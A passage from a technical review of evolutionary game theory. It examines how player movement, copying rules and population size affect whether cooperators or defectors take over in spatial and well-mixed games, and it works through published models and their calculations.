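The flocking model also uses a different copying rule from the 2009 model, which complicates the comparison. Its players use copy-the-best, and they compare average payoffs per neighbour instead of totals. This might affect how long a mixture of strategies lasts, but it can't make one permanent if partners keep changing. Suppose again that everyone gathers in one small patch. Defectors have the highest average payoff there, so under copy-the-best every cooperator switches in a single round. If the flocking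 players ever gathered, they would therefore become uniform even faster than under the 2009 rule, but they never will gather because the flocks are moving apart.

### Certainty without a deadline

The proof alone shows only that the population eventually stops being divided, which may take longer than anyone can observe. It relies on all the players gathering in one patch, and the probability that 1,000 independent wanderers are all in a given patch of that size at a given moment is about 1 in 10<sup>2991</sup>. A time limit based on this event would be a number of rounds with thousands of digits.

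Simulated runs end much faster than that. The curves that Meloni and colleagues published cover at most 100,000 rounds, and a run that Amor and Fort followed at v = 0.1, with punishment, ended in fewer than 6,000. These simulations are evidence that the end comes soon, which the proof does not show. The proof is still needed to rule out a mixed population that lasts forever, because no number of simulations could do so. Simulated runs do not end through freak gatherings, so their speed needs a separate explanation.

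Other populations could satisfy all four premises and still look permanently divided. Suppose a population has settled into a mixture in which individuals keep switching, and that each round carries a 1 in 10 million chance that one strategy starts to take over, however long the mixture has already lasted. The average wait is then 10 million rounds, and a researcher who watches for 100,000 rounds will see a takeover in only about one run in a hundred. The wait can also grow very quickly with the size of the population. Some of the lattice models in which both strategies survive random movement may behave this way.

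Meloni and colleagues write that the winning strategy spreads to the whole population as soon as v is not zero. That is right for any speed if time is unlimited, but a player needs about 1/v² rounds to drift a distance of 1. At v = 0.01, a run of 100,000 rounds is ten times that long, so players have a reasonable chance to mix. At v = 0.000001, the same drift takes a trillion rounds, and after 100,000 rounds a typical player has drifted only about 0.0003. Such a population would be practically indistinguishable from a motionless one during the run, and it would keep a mix of strategies for the same reasons.

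Chen and colleagues simulated v = 0.000001 and found a share of cooperators very close to that in a motionless population. They treated a contact network as fixed once all the players together had gained no more than one new neighbour per round for 1,000 rounds, after an initial period of 5,000 to 100,000 rounds. At this speed, even a player moving in a straight line would cover only 0.1 in 100,000 rounds. Its neighbours would hardly have changed by then, whether or not it had joined a flock, so the result probably describes players who had barely moved rather than players who had settled into lasting partnerships. To test whether slow movement ends a division, a simulation with random headings has to run for many times 1/v² rounds, so each tenfold reduction in speed makes the run a hundred times as long.

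## How a strategy advances through space and which one wins

Simulated populations become uniform far sooner than they would if all the players first had to gather in one place. Clusters grow and shrink at their edges, so a strategy that gains ground along most edges most of the time crosses a region in a time roughly proportional to the region's width. Which strategy gains ground depends on the payoffs of players near the edge, and movement can reverse the outcome.

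### At the edge of a cluster

One example is a square lattice with a player on every site and four neighbours per player. A cooperator pays a cost c each time it plays and gives its partner a benefit of 1. Two cooperators earn 1 − c each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains 1.

Along a straight edge, each cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so it averages 3/4 − c per game. The defector opposite has one cooperating neighbour and averages 1/4, so the cooperator does better if c is below 1/2. Along a diagonal edge, every player has two neighbours of each type, so the cooperator averages 1/2 − c and the defector 1/2. The defector does better there for any positive c, which is why ragged edges help defectors.

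If a cooperator on the straight edge swaps places with the defector opposite, it loses all its cooperating neighbors and averages −c among four defectors. The defector now has four cooperators as neighbors and averages 1, four times its payoff before the swap.

### Players who swap places on a full lattice

*Mobility, fitness collection, and the breakdown of cooperation* (Gelimson, Cremer and Frey, 2013) simulates this game on a line (two neighbours per player) and on a square lattice (four), with opposite ends joined. Its main change to the usual model is that payoffs build up over a player's lifetime instead of coming from a single round. A bacterium, for example, takes up nutrients many times before it reproduces, and it may have had many different neighbours by then.

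Three kinds of event happen at random times:

- **Playing.** Each player starts a game with a random neighbour about five times per lifetime. Its fitness is 1 plus the average payoff from all its games so far.
- **Replacement.** A player can give way to a newcomer of the opposite type. The rate is the sum of the fitnesses of its opposite-type neighbours, divided by its total number of neighbours. The newcomer has no payoff history.
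- **Swapping.** Each player trades places with a random neighbour M times per lifetime on average.

(A "lifetime" here is the average time a player lasts if all its neighbours are of the opposite type and have a fitness of 1.)

Starting from a random half-and-half mixture, the players soon formed clusters, and then one type took over. Without swapping, cooperators won if the cost was below about 0.347 on the line or 0.163 on the square lattice. Above those limits, defectors won. The limits changed with mobility as follows:

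| Swaps per lifetime (M) | Cost limit on the line | Cost limit on the square lattice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | 0.163 |
| 0.5 | 0.362 | 0.161 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the well-mixed limit, in which the share x of cooperators changes at the rate −cx(1 − x), a case of the replicator equation. Cooperators then decline whenever the cost c is positive.

Gelimson and colleagues describe the fall in the limits as very strong, and say that even a couple of moves per lifetime threaten cooperation. But in their own measurements at M = 0.5, a little movement does almost no harm, and on the line the limit rises by more than the margin of error. They do not explain the rise. It may happen because a cooperator that swaps into defectors' territory keeps the high average payoff it earned among cooperators, which gives it some chance of starting a new cluster there.

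In these simulations, the population ends with one strategy at every level of mobility, including zero, which is a problem for the simple claim that movement causes this outcome. Movement does change which strategy wins. At a cost of 0.1 on the square lattice, motionless players all end up as cooperators, while rapidly swapping players all end up as defectors.

The replacement rule explains why motionless players can become uniform in the swapping model but not in the 2009 model. Under proportional imitation, only the lower earner of a pair can copy the other, so permanent divisions are possible. In the swapping model, either of two neighbouring players with different strategies can be replaced by the other's type, as long as costs are below 1 and both have started to play. Higher fitness makes a type more likely to spread but isn't required. The lattice is also full, so no groups are isolated.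 A finite population is therefore certain to end with a single strategy.

Although one strategy is certain to take over eventually, the strategies could still actively coexist for a very long time first, as they did over some range of costs in earlier Prisoner's Dilemma models on lattices. Gelimson and colleagues looked for such a range and found none, with or without swapping.

The contest is slow when the cost is close to the limit, because neither type has much of an advantage. On a long line, the typical lifetime of a cluster that eventually dies out grows as the inverse square of the difference between the cost and the limit, so halving the difference makes these clusters last four times as long. On the square lattice, halving it makes them last about 2.4 times as long.

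### Why memory matters on a line

At every boundary between cooperators and defectors on a line, the last cooperator and the first defector each have one neighbour of each type, so the cooperator averages 1/2 − c and the defector averages 1/2. If fitness depended only on present neighbours, cooperators should always lose, and in the simulations they did when players remembered only their latest game. On the square lattice, however, cooperators could win even with a memory of one game.

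Gelimson and colleagues checked this with a simplified calculation. Cooperators occupy the left of a line and defectors the right, and only the two players at the boundary between them can change strategy. This pair starts as one cooperator and one defector (CD) and can become two cooperators (CC) or two defectors (DD). Either of these can change back to CD. If the pair spends more time as CC than as DD, the boundary tends to move into the defectors' territory.

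Suppose first that fitness reflects only present neighbours. At the edge, a cooperator has fitness 3/2 − c and a defector has fitness 3/2. Each replaces the other at a rate equal to half its own fitness, because only one of its two neighbours is of the opposite type.

| Change | Rate without memory | Rate with a long memory |
|---|---|---|
| CD to CC | 3/4 − c/2 | 3/4 − c/2 |
| CC to CD | 3/4 | 1/2 |
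| CD to DD | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| DD to CD | 3/4 − c/2 | 1 − c (as published) |

In the long run, the flows between any two states balance. Without memory, the time spent as CC is therefore 1 − 2c/3 times the time spent as CD, and the time spent as DD is 1/(1 − 2c/3) times the time spent as CD. DD is more common than CC at any positive cost, so the cost limit is zero.

To add memory, Gelimson and colleagues assume that the players outside the pair have spent nearly all their lives deep inside their own cluster. The cooperators among them then have fitness 2 − c and the defectors fitness 1. With the published rates, CC and DD are equally common when

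$$\left(\tfrac{3}{2}-c\right)(1-c)=\tfrac{3}{4}, \qquad c=\frac{5-\sqrt{13}}{4}\approx 0.3486$$

which is remarkably close to the simulated 0.347.

However, the last rate in the table appears to be a mistake. Half of a fitness of 2 − c is 1 − c/2, not 1 − c. With this correction, the equation gives a limit of exactly 1/2, and the close agreement disappears. A limit that is too high is to be expected, since real cooperators near a wandering edge have met defectors before and so have a fitness below 2 − c. The correction doesn't change the qualitative conclusion that cooperators need some memory to win on a line, and that with memory they can win at moderate costs. The simulated limits don't depend on the calculation.

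For the square lattice, Gelimson and colleagues did a similar calculation with a 2 × 2 block of changeable players at a straight edge. The block has ten distinct arrangements. The calculation includes swaps but no memory, and they report that it agrees well with the simulations.

They doubt that clustering explains much cooperation in nature. In their view, it works only if an organism takes at least about as long to reach a neighbour's position as it does to reproduce, which they think is rare among microbes.

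### Fronts that advance at a steady speed

When players move quickly, edges are too blurred to treat player by player. It is easier to follow the local share u of one strategy at each point in space. If x is position along a line, the share changes according to a reaction-diffusion equation:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}=D\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}+f(u)$$

The first term on the right describes random movement, which evens out differences between neighbouring places. D here is the diffusion constant, not defectors. The second term, the reaction term, describes how copying or reproduction changes the share at each place, given the mixture there. Together they can produce a travelling front, a transition zone between two strategies that keeps its shape as it moves.

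**A dominant strategy.** Suppose that u is the share of a strategy that does better than its rival in any mixture, and that f(u) = su(1 − u), where s measures the advantage. Far ahead of the front, u is tiny and f(u) is almost equal to su. Substituting an exponential tail that travels at speed V, $u=e^{-\lambda(x-Vt)}$, gives

$$V = D\lambda+\frac{s}{\lambda}$$

The smallest possible value of V is 2√(sD), at λ = √(s/D). Below that speed the tail would have to oscillate around zero, which is impossible because a share can't be negative. Faster fronts are mathematically possible, but a strategy that starts in a limited area settles to the minimum speed. *Travelling waves and dominance of ESS's* (Hutson and Vickers, 1992) gives a more general version of this speed condition, in which s is the largest value of f(u)/u.

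In the swapping model, for example, rapid swapping gives defectors an advantage s equal to the cost c, and D on the square lattice is M/2 in units of one site. If c = 0.1 and M = 20, and swapping at this rate is fast enough for the equation to hold, the front advances at 2√(0.1 × 10) = 2 sites per lifetime. On a 100 × 100 lattice with joined edges, no site is more than about 71 sites from the starting point, so defectors who begin in one small area need about 35 lifetimes to take over. Quadrupling M would double the front's speed.

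**Two strategies that each do better when common.** In a stag hunt, each strategy has the advantage once it is common enough locally. The reaction term is then

$$f(u)=s\,u(1-u)(u-a)$$

where a is the share above which the strategy grows. In a well-mixed population, the strategy would win from any start above a and lose from any start below it.

In space, the direction of the front decides the winner. Durrett (1999), in *Stochastic Spatial Models*, explains how to find the direction without solving the equation. Multiplying the equation for the travelling shape by its slope and integrating makes the diffusion term vanish, and this shows that V has the same sign as the total area under f between 0 and 1. For the function above,

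$$\int_0^1 s\,u(1-u)(u-a)\,du=\frac{s(1-2a)}{12}$$

so the strategy at u = 1 advances only if a is below 1/2. If a is above 1/2 it retreats, and at exactly 1/2 the front stands still. Unlike a dominant strategy, which has a range of possible speeds, this kind of front has only one:

$$V=\sqrt{\frac{sD}{2}}\,(1-2a)$$

For strategies that move equally fast, Hutson and Vickers give an equivalent formula in terms of payoffs. If the strategies move at different speeds, the slower one has an advantage.

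*Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients* (Durrett, 2014) uses a stag hunt in which two stag hunters earn 3 each, two hare hunters earn 1 each, and a stag hunter paired with a hare hunter earns 0 while the hare hunter earns 2. Both strategies earn the same when half the population hunts stag, so a = 1/2 and the front would not move. Suppose two stag hunters earn 4 each instead. Against a stag hunter, hunting stag now earns 4 − 2 = 2 more than hunting hare. Against a hare hunter, hunting hare earns 1 − 0 = 1 more than hunting stag. This gives s = 2 + 1 = 3 and a = 1/3. With D = 1, stag hunting advances at √1.5 × 1/3 ≈ 0.41 units of distance per unit of time.

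If only 20 per cent of a well-mixed population hunted stag at the start, stag hunting would die out. In a population spread over space, it could still win from the same starting share if the stag hunters had a large enough area mostly to themselves.

Durrett and Levin (1994), in *The importance of being discrete (and spatial)*, found the same contrast when they compared four types of model. For two competitors that could each exclude the other, the initial numbers decided the winner both in the well-mixed model and in a model of separate patches in which migrants could go to any patch. In the two models with real distances, the same competitor won whenever it was present at a positive density. It established itself somewhere, and then its territory expanded at a steady rate until it covered everything.

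In a small population, the strategy that would win on a large scale can die out if none of its clusters is large enough to grow. The edge of a round cluster advances more slowly than a straight edge, because more rivals surround it than would border a straight edge of the same length. A common approximation subtracts D/r from the speed, where r is the cluster's radius. In the example above, a cluster of stag hunters would need a radius of more than about 2.4 units to grow. An unlimited space contains such a cluster somewhere by chance, but a population of 1,000 may not.

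Durrett (1999) describes a model with a proven result of this kind. Sites on a lattice are occupied or empty. An occupied site becomes empty at rate δ, and an empty site can fill only if it has a pair of occupied neighbours, so occupants depend on one another much as cooperators do. In a well-mixed version, a dense enough population persists for any δ below 1/4. In the spatial version, the threshold for persistence approaches 2/9 as neighbouring sites exchange their contents faster and faster. When δ is between 2/9 and 1/4, a well-mixed population could persist, but in the spatial version with fast exchange, the empty regions advance and the population dies out.

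With two strategies and one type of player, the strategy that advances is the one that earns more against an evenly mixed population. Economists call this strategy risk-dominant. In games where the two players have different roles, the risk-dominant strategy doesn't always advance. Hofbauer, Hutson and Vickers (1997), in *Travelling waves for games in economics and biology*, constructed coordination games of this type in which A displaces B and B displaces C, but A does not displace C. This could not happen if the risk-dominant strategy always advanced. If players switch to the best reply instead of following the replicator equation, the risk-dominant strategy is again the one that advances.

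### How fast is fast enough?

The equations describe a population of individual players accurately if movement is fast compared with changes of strategy. Durrett (1999) makes this precise with the rapid-stirring limit. Players occupy a lattice with spacing ε, and each pair of neighbouring sites exchanges its contents at rate 1/ε², while the rates of strategy change stay fixed. As ε shrinks to zero, the local share of each strategy follows the reaction-diffusion equation. At ε = 0.1, for example, a unit of distance contains ten sites, and each neighbouring pair exchanges its contents 100 times per unit of time.

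These exchanges make the strategies of neighbouring players almost independent, so f can be calculated as if each player's neighbours were a random sample of the local population. But players still travel only a limited distance between changes of strategy, so separate regions can contain different mixtures of strategies. A fully well-mixed population has no separate regions and therefore no fronts.

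Calculating f requires the model's actual rules. Durrett and Levin show that the correct limiting equation can behave quite differently from the well-mixed equation with a diffusion term added.

Rapid stirring removes the clustering that cooperators need in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the front always moves in the defectors' favour. The equation can therefore explain why fast-moving populations can end with only defectors, but not why slow-moving ones can end with only cooperators.

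In the 2009 model, where players move on a plane, cooperators win at speeds far below rapid stirring. If a player at the edge of a cluster has a one-in-nine chance of switching strategy each round, strategies there can change roughly a thousand times before the neighbourhood changes once at v = 0.01, and about ten times at v = 0.1.

Amor and Fort's simulations with 5 per cent nonsocial punishment support the same conclusion. The average payoffs give a = 1/2, so under rapid stirring neither strategy should advance across a straight front. Yet cooperators took over even at v = 0.2.

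A reaction-diffusion equation can also hold without rapid movement if payoffs have only a small effect on fitness. Durrett (2014) studied motionless players on lattices of three or more dimensions, where fitness is 1 plus a very small multiple of the payoff. Most replacements then happen by chance, and selection slowly changes each strategy's local share. Chance replacement creates clustering, which the limiting equation accounts for with a modified payoff table. This clustering can let cooperators advance in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

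Whether selection favours cooperators depends on the order of birth and death. In "death-birth" updating, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness. In "birth-death" updating, players reproduce in proportion to their fitness and each offspring replaces a random neighbour. Durrett proves a criterion for which of two strategies selection favours in each case. By this criterion, in the game with benefit 1 and cost c, selection favours cooperators under death-birth updating if c is less than 1 divided by the number of neighbours, or 1/6 on a cubic lattice. Selection never favours them under birth-death updating.

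The swapping model uses a form of birth-death updating, yet motionless cooperators won at costs of up to 0.163 on the square lattice. The two results are compatible because payoffs in that model can be as large as the baseline fitness of 1 and the lattice has only two dimensions. Together they show that the direction of a front can depend on the strength of selection and the order of replacement, even when the game is the same and nobody moves.

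## What a well-mixed population predicts for the same games

A well-mixed population always ends up with only defectors in the weak Prisoner's Dilemma. In a snowdrift game under proportional imitation, however, it settles into a mixture of cooperators and defectors, so thorough mixing alone is not enough to leave a population with a single strategy.

### The replicator equation

Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large well-mixed population. Each player meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, so the average payoffs per game are

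$$f_C = Rx + S(1-x), \qquad f_D = Tx + P(1-x)$$

The replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, makes each strategy grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. That average is $xf_C+(1-x)f_D$, and subtracting it from $f_C$ leaves $(1-x)(f_C-f_D)$. The share of cooperators therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(f_C-f_D)$$

Proportional imitation leads to the same equation. Suppose defectors earn more. A random player is a cooperator with probability $x$. A cooperator picks a defector to compare with with probability $1-x$, then switches with a probability proportional to $f_D-f_C$. No defector switches to cooperation, so the expected loss of cooperators per round is proportional to $x(1-x)(f_D-f_C)$. The same argument with the roles exchanged applies when cooperators earn more. If everyone plays with everyone, the 2009 rule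 divides the payoff difference per game by $b$, so one round corresponds to $1/b$ units of time in the equation.

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind the equation: the population is infinite, players meet at random (or all play one another), nobody mutates, and strategies change in direct proportion to payoff differences. Copy-the-best violates the last assumption because a tiny payoff difference has the same effect as a large one.

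### Solving it for each game

The difference $f_C-f_D$ is a straight line in x, so it crosses zero at most once. Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*, gives the crossing point as

$$x^*=\frac{S-P}{T+S-R-P}$$

All-D is stable if P > S, because a rare cooperator then earns less than the defectors around it. All-C is stable if R > T. When neither is stable, the population moves to the mixture at x\*. When both are stable, the strategy that takes over depends on which side of x\* the population starts. *2×2 games* (Hauert, 2003) describes a fourth case, with R > T and S > P, in which cooperators take over from any mixed start and there is no dilemma.

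With R = 1 and P = 0, the three games work out as follows:

| Game | Payoffs | dx/dt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Prisoner's Dilemma | T = b, S = 0 | −(b − 1)x²(1 − x) | all-D |
| Snowdrift | T = 1 + r, S = 1 − r | x(1 − x)(1 − r − x) | a share 1 − r of cooperators |
| Stag hunt (example) | T = 0.65, S = −0.65 | x(1 − x)(x − 0.65) | all-C from above 65 per cent cooperators, all-D from below |

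In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperators earn x and defectors earn bx. The gap shrinks as cooperators become rare, because defectors have fewer of them to exploit, so the last part of the decline is very slow. Starting from equal numbers with b = 1.1, cooperators fall to 10 per cent after about 112 rounds of the 2009 copying rule, but reach 1 per cent only after about 1,130. If a cooperator also lost 0.1 whenever it met a defector, the gap would stay at 0.1 and cooperators would fall to 1 per cent in about 55 rounds.

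The snowdrift game has a single parameter r between 0 and 1, which measures the cost of cooperation relative to its benefit. At r = 0.2, cooperators earn more than defectors when they make up less than 80 per cent of the population, and earn less above that. Copying therefore pushes the share of cooperators towards 80 per cent from either side. At that share, everyone averages 1 − r² = 0.96, slightly less than the 1 they would earn if all cooperated.

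Better mixing can speed up a takeover in games like the stag hunt. *Turbulent mixing controls fixation of growing antagonistic populations* (2024) simulates two competing strains with a tipping point like the stag hunt's, and one strain reached fixation sooner when the fluid was mixed more strongly.

*Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008) checks the equation against simulations in which every player is linked to every other and players copy one another by proportional imitation. The outcomes match in all these games.

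### Where local populations end differently

In the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 1.1, a well-mixed population would end with only defectors even if 99 per cent of its players cooperated at first. But the slowest-moving populations in the 2009 model ended with only cooperators, so mixing cannot explain that outcome.

Local interaction can also reverse the result of a stag hunt. Roca and colleagues ran the game in the table on a lattice of stationary players, each with eight neighbours, using proportional imitation. Half the players cooperated at the start, below the 65 per cent needed for cooperation to spread in a well-mixed population. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours soon disappeared, but those in cooperative patches survived, and their clusters eventually spread across the whole lattice.

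The same can happen when players move. In *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008), Sicardi, Fort and colleagues let players hop at random on a partly empty lattice and copy the neighbour with the highest payoff. In stag hunts with T = 0.9, when players hopped whenever they had room, they all became cooperators at high densities for every negative value of S in the comparison. With S = −0.5, a well-mixed population would need to start with more than 83 per cent cooperators to reach full cooperation.

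The snowdrift game is the most useful test of whether mixing alone removes a strategy, because both strategies survive under the replicator equation. Chen and colleagues put the game into their flocking model and averaged 200 runs that started with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. At r = 0.2 the population could become all cooperators, while the replicator equation gives 80 per cent cooperators.

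Full mixing would also end in all-C under the copy-the-best rule that Chen and colleagues used, so this is not a case in which movement removes a strategy that full mixing would keep. The 80 per cent figure assumes proportional imitation instead. If 500 cooperators and 500 defectors all played one another at r = 0.2, cooperators would average about 0.9 and defectors about 0.6. All the defectors would see that cooperators had the highest payoffs and would switch in the first round.

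At r = 0.6 the same calculation gives cooperators a payoff of 0.7 and defectors 0.8, so full mixing with copy-the-best would leave only defectors, whereas the replicator equation predicts 40 per cent cooperators. The simulations fit this pattern reasonably well. As the initial density rose, giving each player more partners, cooperators at r = 0.2 increased steadily until they took over, while at r = 0.6 their share peaked at an intermediate density and then fell.

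The results of Sicardi and colleagues for the snowdrift game need the same care. With T = 1.4, half the lattice occupied and moderate hopping, the population became all-C for S between 0.4 and 1. The replicator equation gives between 50 and 71 per cent cooperators over that range. With copy-the-best and an even start, however, full mixing would also produce all-C whenever S is above 0.4, because cooperators would average (1 + S)/2 and defectors 0.7. (Copy-the-best does not explain away their stag hunt result. At S = −0.5, full mixing from an even start would turn everyone into a defector in one round.)

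A well-mixed snowdrift population can keep both strategies or end up with one, depending on how its players copy each other. To show that movement itself eliminates one strategy, a simulation would have to use proportional imitation or compare its moving players with a well-mixed population that follows the same copying rule.

### Cooperation that rises and then falls with speed

Cardillo and colleagues applied the 2009 movement scheme to a public goods game, in which players meet in groups instead of pairs. Each cooperator contributes a fixed amount to a common pot, and defectors contribute nothing. The pot then grows by a multiplication factor, and all members share it equally. Every player hosts one group of itself and its neighbours, so a player with six neighbours takes part in seven groups each round.

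Suppose four members of a group of seven cooperate by contributing 1 each, and their contributions are multiplied by 5.75 to make a pot of 23. Each member receives about 3.29, which leaves the cooperators with 2.29 after their contributions. If one of them defected, the pot would be 17.25, but the defector would keep its whole share of 2.46. A player who contributes 1 gets back only 5.75/7, or about 0.82, from that contribution. If all seven contributed, however, each would end up with 4.75.

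In a well-mixed population with groups of n players and a factor F, cooperators earn F/n − 1 more per group than defectors for each unit they contribute. This difference does not depend on how many others cooperate. The replicator equation therefore leads to all-D when F is below n and all-C when F is above n, with no stable mixture of the two strategies.

The simulations used 2 players per unit of area, an average of 6.3 neighbours each, which Cardillo and colleagues treat as six neighbours and groups of seven. In motionless populations, cooperation rose from nearly zero to nearly complete as the factor increased from about 5 to 8. At high speed the change became sharper and moved to about 7, as the well-mixed calculation predicts. When the factor is clearly above 7, cooperators win in a well-mixed population too, so fast movement does not favour defectors in every game.

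At a factor of 5.75, average cooperation increased with speed up to about v = 0.02, where it was well above its level without movement. It then declined and vanished beyond about v = 0.1. This limit is close to the one in the 2009 Prisoner's Dilemma, although the game and density differ.

Cardillo and colleagues explain the peak as a compromise between cooperators moving enough to find one another and staying together long enough to form a cohesive cluster. At v = 0.02 a player takes about 2,500 rounds to drift a distance of 1, which gives a cluster time to grow through copying before its members disperse. At v = 0.1 the same drift takes about 100 rounds. Each player then mixes with the wider population too quickly for cooperators to keep meeting mostly cooperators, and a factor of 5.75 is too low for them to win without that advantage.

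The decline at high speed is well supported, because the model approaches a limit that can be calculated independently. The slowest populations had barely begun to mix when the runs ended, which makes the rise harder to interpret. At v = 0.001, a player typically drifts only about 0.22 over a full run of 50,000 rounds, and Cardillo and colleagues averaged cooperation over the second half. Some of the rise may therefore reflect how far the runs had progressed, and longer runs might move the peak to a lower speed. The 2009 runs at b = 1.1, which continued until nobody could change strategy, showed no such rise among moving populations.

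The effect of movement depended on the factor as well as the speed. Slow movement let cooperation begin at a lower factor than in motionless populations. At very low speeds, going from there to full cooperation took a larger increase in the factor. At somewhat higher speeds, cooperation both began and became complete at lower factors than without movement.

Cardillo and colleagues also varied the interaction distance at v = 0.01. To compare groups of different sizes, they divided the factor by the average group size, which puts the well-mixed threshold at 1. Cooperation was easiest at an intermediate distance, and the threshold approached 1 as groups grew large. They attribute the best distance to percolation, which they say occurs at a distance of about 1.77. But percolation with an interaction distance of 1 requires 1.436 players per unit of area, so at their density of 2 it should occur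 at a distance of about 0.85. If cooperation did best near 1.77, where each player has about 20 neighbours, percolation alone does not explain it.

### Fast movement does not give everyone the same partners

"Well-mixed" can mean that everyone plays everyone, or that each player meets a few partners drawn at random from the whole population. The replicator equation is the same for both, but they can differ in a finite population. Herrerías-Azcué, Pérez-Muñuzuri and Galla (2017), in *Fast flowing populations are not well mixed*, simulated individuals in a stirred fluid to measure the difference.

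In their model, a random individual dies and a neighbour within a fixed distance fills the gap, with a probability proportional to its fitness. Fitness is constant and doesn't depend on a game. If only one neighbour is within range, it fills the gap however unfit it is. Small neighbourhoods therefore weaken selection, even when stirring makes every pair equally likely to meet over time.

When fitness differences are small and stirring is fast, a mutant's effective advantage is its real advantage multiplied by 1 − h, where h is the average of 1 divided by the number of neighbours, taken over individuals with at least one neighbour. In a population of 100 where everyone competes with everyone, a single mutant with a 5 per cent advantage takes over in about 4.8 per cent of runs. With about four neighbours on average, h is roughly 0.32, and the chance drops to about 3.4 per cent. A mutant with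 no advantage would take over in 1 per cent of runs.

The stirring also has to be fast compared with the rate of deaths and births, so that each time an individual takes part in a death or birth, its neighbourhood is unrelated to its previous one. In one example with 100 individuals, neighbourhoods took about 5 units of time to become unrelated to earlier ones. Herrerías-Azcué and colleagues estimate that their formula holds in this example if at most about 2.5 deaths occur per unit of time in the whole population.

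Small neighbourhoods have a different effect under the 2009 copying rule, because a player compares itself with someone it has just played. Suppose players move so fast that everyone has about four new neighbours each round. A lone cooperator surrounded by defectors earns nothing, while each of its neighbours earns b from it. It becomes a defector with a probability of roughly one in five under the 2009 rule, so it lasts only a few rounds. The replicator equation gives a much slower decline, because the average defector in a large population earns almost nothing from so few cooperators. Both end in all-D, but the equation greatly overestimates how long rare cooperators last when fast players meet only a few others at a time.

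### How long a mixture lasts in a finite population

Under the replicator equation, a snowdrift population can stay mixed forever because the equation assumes infinitely many players. In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually removes one of the strategies, provided that either can replace the other at any mixture. *Large Fluctuations in Anti-Coordination Games on Scale-Free Graphs* (2017) calls such a mixture "metastable".

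In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring (2006) calculated how the waiting time depends on population size N. In each step of their model, one player reproduces with probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a random player. They averaged the number of steps a single mutant needs to take over, counting only the runs in which it succeeds.

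| Game | Steps to take over, in a large population |
|---|---|
| One strategy always earns more, or each does better when common | proportional to N ln N |
| Both strategies always earn the same | N(N − 1) |
| Stable mixture | grows exponentially with N |

The average time a successful takeover takes is the same whichever strategy the mutant uses, even when one is far more likely to succeed. Antal and Scheuring prove this by pairing each path from one mutant to a full takeover with the same path run backwards. The two paths take the same time, and their probabilities differ by the same factor in every pair, so that factor cancels out of the average.

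In a snowdrift game with r = 0.5, two cooperators earn 1 each, two defectors earn 0, and in a mixed pair the cooperator earns 0.5 and the defector 1.5. The stable mixture is half cooperators and half defectors. For large populations, the formulas give a waiting time until one strategy remains that grows roughly as 1.125<sup>N</sup>, apart from a much slower factor of √N. Each additional player makes the wait about one eighth longer, so 100 additional players multiply it by about 130,000. In a game where one strategy always earns more, going from 100 to 200 players would only slightly more than double the number of steps.

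The growth is slower at r = 0.2, about 1.9 per cent per additional player, because the stable mixture is closer to all-C and a smaller fluctuation can remove the defectors. But for 1,000 players the exponential factor is above 100 million, so a simulation of that size would normally end long before either strategy disappeared.

*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* reports that in games with a stable mixture, stronger selection can make the wait for one strategy to take over even longer. When payoffs have more influence, the rarer strategy recovers more reliably after chance reduces its numbers.

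Proportional imitation delays fixation even more, because only the lower earner can copy. If players update one at a time, a snowdrift population in which everyone plays everyone moves back and forth around x\* and never becomes uniform. If they all update at once, as in the 2009 model, the population becomes uniform only if every player in the lower-earning group switches in the same round. With r = 0.2 and 790 cooperators among 1,000 players, each of the 210 defectors has about a 1 in 170 chance of switching, and the probability that all 210 switch together is less than 1 in 10<sup>467</sup>.

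These long waits also occur only if players play enough games before selection acts. Roca and colleagues varied the number of randomly matched games between replacements in a snowdrift game whose stable mixture is about 19 per cent cooperators. With many games, the population stayed near that mixture for a time that grew exponentially with N, but with one game it became all-D in a time roughly proportional to N.

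The payoffs in that example were 1 for mutual cooperation, 0.01 for mutual defection, and 0.2 and 1.8 for the cooperator and the defector in a mixed pair. After a single game, only its two players have earned anything. If they use different strategies, the defector is nine times as likely to reproduce. If they use the same strategy, that strategy reproduces, but cooperators are paired with each other no more often than expected by chance. Defectors therefore gain on average at every mixture, even when cooperators are so rare that they would earn more over many games. A well-mixed population can thus lose a strategy quickly if players meet very few partners before selection acts, even when the replicator equation predicts that both strategies will survive.

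## Three strategies that beat one another in a cycle

When strategies compete as in rock-paper-scissors, each beats one rival and loses to the other, so none is best overall. Enough movement can still leave the population with only one strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, fast movement leaves only defectors because they earn more in any mixture, but that explanation cannot apply here because no strategy has a lasting advantage.

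*Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues, 2014) reviews similar cycles in nature, among lizards, bacteria, and marine organisms that overgrow one another. In the models below, when two individuals with different strategies meet, the winner converts or kills the loser, and neither compares payoffs.

### Chance in a well-mixed population

Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors, and suppose that winners convert losers at the same rate in all three pairings. In an infinite well-mixed population, the share of rock changes at the rate

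$$\frac{dr}{dt}=r(s-p)$$

because rock gains from scissors and loses to paper. The equations for paper and scissors have the same form, and together they keep the product rps constant. A population that starts with 50 per cent rock, 30 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors has a product of 0.03, and it cycles forever through other mixtures with that product. No strategy can die out, since the product would then be zero.

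*Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2006) showed that each chance event shifts a finite population slightly off its cycle, and nothing pushes it back. The population's distance from the balanced mixture changes like that of a random walker in two dimensions with diffusion constant D = 1/(12N), where N is the number of individuals. Such a walker takes an average time of R²/(4D) = 3R²N to get a distance R from its start.

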